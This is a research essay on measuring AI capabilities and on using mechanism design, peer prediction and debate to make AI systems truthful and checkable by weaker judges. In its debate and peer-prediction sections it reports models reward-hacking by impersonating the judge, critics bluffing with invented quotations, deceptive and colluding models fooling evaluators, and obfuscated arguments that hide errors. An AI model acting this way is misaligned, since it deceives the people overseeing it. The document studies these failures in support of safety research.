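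*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated OpenAI's o3 to have a time horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's chart before the update showed horizons doubling every four months. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models were weaker where success depends on judgement, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

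METR needed the longer tasks because, as it acknowledged in January (METR, 2026), its collection contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This is because, under the formula, if a model solves every task, any sufficiently high ability fits its results equally well.

METR also cautions that an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean a model can do a professional's daily work. The people METR hires have little context for a task, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. The tasks are self-contained and software can check the answers, whereas most jobs are messier. In follow-up research, models did substantially worse when METR judged the overall quality of their work.

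The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that changes all the horizons by the same proportion does not affect their growth rate.

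Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better. But their estimates of the models' abilities, once rescaled, almost exactly matched the original time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where minutes are a misleading unit for it.

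### Where one scale is not enough

How long a task takes people does not always track how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding videos, and that later research found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. These tasks might still share a common scale of difficulty, but human time would be a poor measure of it.

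The scale fails if different questions are hard for different models. If one model is good at law and bad at programming, and another is the reverse, no single order of difficulty suits both. The same happens when some of the answers were in one model's training data. Measurement invariance therefore matters here too, but between models rather than between groups of people.

METR's data show that a model's success on a task depends on a good deal besides the model's overall ability and the time the task takes people. METR runs each model on each task several times. If ability and human time fixed the chance of success, and the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about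 a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is an average over tasks, including some that the model is nearly certain to complete and others that it is nearly certain to fail.

Questions can also fit a single scale without measuring what the benchmark's name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks for construct validity. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), they screened 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing venues and reviewed 445. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance. In 27%, researchers chose at least some of the material because it was convenient, and many benchmarks relied on unclear or disputed definitions of what they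 measured.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends the checks psychologists use. For instance, scores on several mathematical reasoning benchmarks should agree, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities. Criterion validity requires evidence from outside the benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

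## Did mechanism design from economics make AI systems truthful?

Mechanism design is the part of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by revealing what they know. One of its tools, the proper scoring rule, has helped language models state their confidence more accurately when someone can check their answers. Methods for answers that nobody can check have worked in some trials, but they can reward a falsehood if enough models repeat it. Work on dishonest human raters has so far produced mostly theorems, several of them discouraging.

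### Getting people to reveal what they know

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) on mechanism design uses the example of Erika, who owns a piano that Peter might buy. Each knows what the piano is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. Economists call this private information. Ideally, they would trade whenever Peter values the piano more than Erika does.

Suppose both write down a price, and they trade at the halfway point if Peter's price is higher. Erika gains by writing more than her true value, because this usually raises the price and loses her a sale only when the two prices are close and the sale was worth little to her. Peter gains by writing less than his. If their values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best they can manage is to trade when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. For example, they don't trade a piano worth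 0.5 to Erika and 0.7 to Peter.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. He later called a mechanism incentive compatible if everyone does best by being truthful. According to the revelation principle, developed by several economists in the 1970s, an incentive-compatible mechanism can achieve anything that another mechanism achieves in equilibrium, a situation where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Economists can therefore search only among truthful mechanisms. For example, Erika and Peter could report their true values under a rule that allows a trade only if the gap is at least 1/4. They no longer need to exaggerate, because the rule already makes the adjustment. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary mechanism can make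 every worthwhile trade happen in a case like this.

### Training changes the participants

These theorems take people's preferences as given. Erika knows how much she wants the piano before anyone proposes a rule, and the rule affects only what she does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that an AI system seems different from a person because its designer sets its goal. In reinforcement learning, the reward adjusts the model's weights, which may change the model's preferences as well as its behavior.

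Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely even if the model doesn't understand the scoring rule or care about its score. But a theorem about incentives shows only which behaviour would earn the highest reward, not whether training will find that behaviour or what the model will do after training. Erika would stop exaggerating as soon as it stopped benefiting her, whereas a trained model keeps behaving as it learned to, even when that behaviour is no longer rewarded. A model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to say whatever scores well may earn the same reward in training and behave differently afterwards.

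### Rewarding honest probabilities

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is p but states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is smallest when q equals p, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by honestly reporting p. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Some other reasonable-looking penalties encourage exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance instead of its square, the forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

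A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The logarithmic score is a proper rule whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is the usual measure of error in pre-training, where the outcome is the next token. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect pre-training to leave a model fairly well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true.

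Later training can undo this. Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. When the stated confidence is honest, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0. The logarithmic score would not work here, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

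Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require information from more than one paragraph, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
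|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The separate confidence model, which predicts whether the first model's answers are right, did nearly as well, but it requires running two large models.

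A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it got 62% of the questions right and always stated a confidence of 62%, it would have no calibration error, and its average Brier penalty would be 0.24. The trained model's penalty was 0.21, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. On other tasks, its calibration error was less than half that of the model rewarded only for correctness, but still large. The theorem guarantees that honesty earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that honesty will carry over to new questions.

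### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage the same overconfidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because a guess has some chance of earning the point, a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

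They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6 and should answer "I don't know" instead. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

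The proof that guessing raises a model's expected score is simple and applies to any model. The claim that models still make things up for this reason rests on argument rather than experiment. A benchmark can affect a model only if developers train it on similar rewards or use the scores to choose between versions. Damani and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some support, since rewarding only correctness made calibration worse on other tasks. The proposed remedy depends on whether the people who run the main benchmarks adopt it.

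### Scoring answers that nobody can check

A scoring rule can be used only when the right answer is known. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction, which instead scores each person's report by how well it predicts another person's.

Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and diners enjoy 80% of meals at a good restaurant and 30% at a bad one. A diner who enjoyed their meal should then put the chance that the next diner enjoys theirs at 66%, and a diner who didn't should put it at 41%. The organiser turns each diner's report into the matching forecast and gives it a Brier penalty based on what the next diner reports. If the next diner is honest, a diner who enjoyed their meal expects a penalty of 0.22 for saying so and 0.29 for lying.

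Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but it isn't the only one. If all the diners report a good meal whatever they ate, each gets a penalty of only 0.11. They do better by colluding than by being honest, and the organiser learns nothing. The organiser also has to know the figures of 80% and 30% in advance.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for this knowledge by also asking people to predict how others will answer. Each answer's score is

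score = log (actual share of people who give the answer / average predicted share)

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) illustrates the scoring with the question of whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so tend to think it is more common than other people do. They therefore expect the group to underestimate how many will say yes, so they should expect "yes" to score best. By the same reasoning, honest taxpayers should expect "no" to score best. If 30% say yes and the geometric mean of the predictions was 20%, "yes" scores log 1.5, or 0.41.

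The proof assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Weaver and Prelec doubted that real people would meet these conditions, so they tested the method. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of them invented. Participants who could win $25 for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the control group did, but about as many of the real ones. This held even when the researchers also paid them 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In another experiment, the researchers paid people based on their scores without any explanation, and those people claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. Of these tests, this one is most like training a model, because people adjusted to a reward whose rule they did not know.

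A related method tries to find the correct answer to a factual question by choosing the one that is more popular than people predicted. For instance, many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who know it is Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong. Harrisburg can therefore get more votes than predicted even if it loses. MIT News reported that this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

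### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. Model s earns

score = log P(answer of t, given answer of s) − log P(answer of t)

for each other model t. P is the expert's estimate. The second term removes any reward for an answer that the expert could have predicted anyway. If the diners always reported a good meal, and the expert knew this, they would all score zero.

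An earlier theorem shows that if all the models start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium here and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty remains approximately the best policy when beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts. But a dishonest equilibrium can give the same reward, because if every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as accurately.

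In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers, without an answer key, to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million weights. Training on direct judgments from a model with 7 billion weights worked less well.

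The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone and so relies more on what the other models wrote. They found the same pattern with Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, which had learned to mislead people without being instructed to.

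Using a stronger expert could make peer prediction fail. When Qiu and colleagues compared the scores with whether answers were correct, the correlation was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion weights but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so the larger expert's scores tended to be higher for wrong answers. A direct judge with 7 billion weights achieved 0.24, better than any version of peer prediction in that experiment. The method did best in subjects where answers are easiest to check. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

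Collusion also remains a problem. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones when only one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. Honest models did better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The theorems cover only the case where a single model deviates while the rest are honest, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs more research.

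Models can also be rewarded for false answers without colluding. If several learned the same misconception from similar training data, their honest answers will predict one another and so earn high scores. The theorems guarantee a reward for reporting what one believes, whether or not it is true.

### Raters with something to gain

The economists' assumption is more plausible for human raters, because people have preferences before anyone asks for their feedback. They may also misreport those preferences to influence the model. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that any voting rule based on rankings can be manipulated this way, unless it lets one voter decide everything or can only choose between two options.

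Raters can manipulate reward models trained in the ordinary way like this. In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and the reward model puts B first. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, their favorite, A, comes first instead, because it wins an average of 60% of its comparisons, while C wins 50% and B wins 40%.

In simple cases, changing how feedback is combined can remove the incentive to lie. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two think it deserves a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three rate honestly, the average is 5, but the third person can lower it to 4 by giving a 0. The median is 6 either way, so the third person gains nothing by lying if the median is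 used.

A method for learning from human feedback is strategy-proof if every rater does best by being honest, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that with k raters, any such method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof turns the feedback into a vote, for which the only strategy-proof methods obey one rater or always choose between the same two options. For example, a method that obeys one of ten raters will choose an answer worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others over an answer worth 0.99 to everyone, so the average benefit is 0.1 instead of 0.99.

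This is a worst case, and ignoring the problem can be even worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, under one existing method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something none of the raters cares about. Their own method estimates each rater's preferences, cautiously allows for errors and takes the median for each feature of an answer. It is approximately strategy-proof, and it approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof assumes that the features can vary independently, which is often untrue of text because, for example, a thorough answer is hard to keep short.

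These results are theorems, and Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test whether real raters lie. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT probably had little to gain by lying, but people rating a public chatbot's answers about their own political party might gain more.

### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it to deliberately choose a rule for combining feedback, because training a reward model on mixed feedback already applies one implicitly. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three respected voting rules each produce a different winner.

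They are particularly concerned about near-duplicates. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, and the option with the most first choices wins. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Chatbots often produce several nearly identical answers, and such duplicates badly affect the Borda count, which ordinary reward models can follow.

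One proposal is to have a group of people rank the answers to each question, combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule, and train the reward model on the result. Another is to train a model that predicts how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and then combine the predictions for a representative sample of the population. This would make it clear whose preferences count and how much, but the result would be only as accurate as the predictions.

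Conitzer and colleagues argued for research but did not test these proposals. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the work that followed, including proofs that some alignment methods violate desirable properties of voting rules under certain conditions. Developers have also experimented with public input. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, which Conitzer and colleagues cite, members of the public helped choose the principles for training a model.

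### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from a different part of economics, the theory of incomplete contracts. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Contracts have such gaps because nobody can foresee every event, writing everything down costs too much, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, so designers should expect gaps and plan for them.

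A useful lesson comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's work on jobs with several tasks. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could teach a self-driving car to be inconsiderate to other drivers. The lesson transfers well to AI because it assumes only that behaviour follows the reward, and experiments on reward over-optimisation show similar damage.

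Other parts of the analogy are weaker. When an owner cannot specify everything a manager should do, economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the manager, who then keeps the profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that the equivalent for a robot is to give it the true human utility function. But alignment researchers are looking for a way to do that, so the advice restates the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest more limited versions, such as rewarding a photo-tagging system partly for its effect on the whole business.

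Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasize most the unwritten terms that courts and customs add to a contract. If a vase appears in the path of a worker who is paid to move boxes, the worker will walk around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. They conclude that AI systems will need a way to consult human norms, but they do not build or test one. Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from text, and can usually say that the vase should not be broken. But the worker also expects to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if the vase breaks. A model does not start out with these reasons to act on what it knows, so its training has to supply a substitute.

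## Did debate, modelled on interactive proofs, let weak judges check strong models?

Peer prediction scores answers that nobody can check, whereas debate tries to make such answers checkable by having two AI models argue in front of a weaker judge. It borrows from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a weak verifier can check claims it could never work out alone. Debate has helped judges who could not see the evidence, but results have been mixed when judges and debaters saw the same material. In 2026 it also worked as a training method, although researchers had to stop one debater from exploiting the judge. The theory still has a gap, because an argument can contain an error that neither debater can find.

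### Checking a stronger prover

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, randomly decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

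In complexity theory, the person asking is the verifier and the friend is the prover. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. The verifier may use only polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

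Shamir's verifier uses random algebraic tests that look nothing like ordinary argument. With a second prover who wants to expose the first, the verifier can do something simpler. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6. She must say how many are in each half, Bob challenges one half, and they repeat this until a single number is left:

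| Range in dispute | Alice's claims for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. A billion numbers would take only about 30 rounds, and the judge would still only have to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end. If Alice's first answer is correct, she can tell the truth throughout, and Bob has no false claim to challenge.

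The general theorem treats the judge as a polynomial-time program H. For a question q, Alice can win if

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

Here x₁, x₃ and so on are Alice's statements, and the others are Bob's. Any problem in PSPACE can be written in this form for some judge H, so a debate gives the right answer if both sides play perfectly. A judge who just checks a finished answer can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify.

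### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues called these results analogies. They wrote that whether debate works depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Perfect play is the least realistic assumption. In the original theory, the honest debater may need an exponential number of steps, which no model can carry out. Training may also fail to find the best strategy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win in polynomial time. But the debaters must then write out the whole argument in a form people can check, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impractically long even when the AI's own computation is short.

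The theorem also requires a judge who makes no mistakes. The result of a debate can depend on one final step, so a single error there can lead the judge to pick the wrong winner. Human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, a concern Irving and colleagues raised, and language-model judges have their own weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers. As in RLHF, training can teach models to exploit any error the judge makes regularly.

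Finally, the argument has to divide into parts that the judge can check. The task of counting primes divides neatly, but an experienced doctor may recognise an illness without being able to give a chain of reasons that a layperson could verify.

### Hidden evidence

Irving and colleagues ran a first test without language. They trained a small network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. After debates with six pixels, it favoured the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance. When it could instead win by getting the judge to choose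 any wrong digit, the honest program won only 74.4% of six-pixel debates.

Random pixels are a weak baseline because an honest program can help just by choosing informative ones. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* improves on the experiment by adding a comparison with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Most later studies of debate also make this comparison.

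In 2024 Akbir Khan and others had language models debate questions about stories, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Weaker models judging the debates answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% without help, and people answered 88%, compared with 60%. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained debaters on the same kind of task. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reported that debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

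These are good results, but quoting a decisive passage gives the judge new evidence, which is easier than helping the judge reason about existing evidence. Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested the harder case in 2024, with weak models judging mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, and found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate also did not consistently beat judges who answered alone unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

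### When everyone sees the same material

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps in this harder case. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

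Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited also involved the most capable models. Removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

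Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. Their human judges chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

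The comparison favours debate less than it appears to, because the debate group started at 41% accuracy and would have risen to 50% if the debates had merely made people unsure enough to guess. The consultancy group could not have improved this way. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

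### Using debate to train models

Irving and colleagues had proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model this way on difficult mathematics problems. The model learned to act both as a solver, who wrote solutions, and as a critic, who criticised them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times on whether its final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, and the critic's was the share against. The judge did not change during training, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

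Trained with a critic, the solver peaked at 74.7% accuracy on new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The critic made a larger difference later in training. Without one, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is useful because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they do not know when to stop training.

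The critic could also fool the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They think debaters trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a 150-word limit also keeps the critic from fully explaining some real errors.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level of debates with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training, where critics learn to bluff, than in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where nobody trained the critic to win.

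*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar experiment with smaller models and easier mathematics. When the judge was weak, the solver improved more with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The main results come from one training run per method.

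Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, imitated training with less compute by generating many attempts and keeping the most successful. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

The DeepMind experiment is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a judge during training. However, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, so it was supervising a model only moderately better than itself. The problems were also mathematical, with definite answers, and a persuasive falsehood may be harder to expose on a question of policy or taste.

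### An error that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers found ways to block several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and later change what it meant. With AI debaters, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued. The researchers found no answer to what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain errors that the opponent can't find and so can't point out to the judge.

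Prime numbers again provide an example. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N always leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation does not reveal that 91 = 7 × 13. Now take a number with 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run this kind of test and know that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The debate might go like this:

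1. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor.
2. Bob knows that one of her ten claims is false, but not which one, so he has to guess.
3. Alice divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and Bob guesses again.
4. After about 300 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it is a factor.

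Bob wins only if he guesses correctly every time, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. He won the debate about counting primes because he knew the true count for every range.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this exact trick to work, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. In the physics debates, the dishonest arguments were harder to recognise. A debater builds one by adding plausible claims that would probably be true if the false answer were right, but have about an even chance of being true when that answer is wrong. The argument soon rests on several false claims, and even the debater does not know which ones.

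An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both cases, one debater says a long argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains an error somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or that still hold if a few steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

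### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of these is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. In the last round, her reward is

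reward = a × (t − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, t is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and a is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, t comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of claims, so contradicting himself lowers his score.

To see why this helps, suppose the argument about factors has only one round, and Bob gives each of Alice's ten claims a probability of 90%. If she picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the factor was. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can keep a consistently dishonest Alice's average reward close to zero in this way, using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can get a positive average reward if she knows the answer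 to every smaller claim and her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. In the argument about factors, one false claim out of ten is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 10. The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10.

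The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and corrected.

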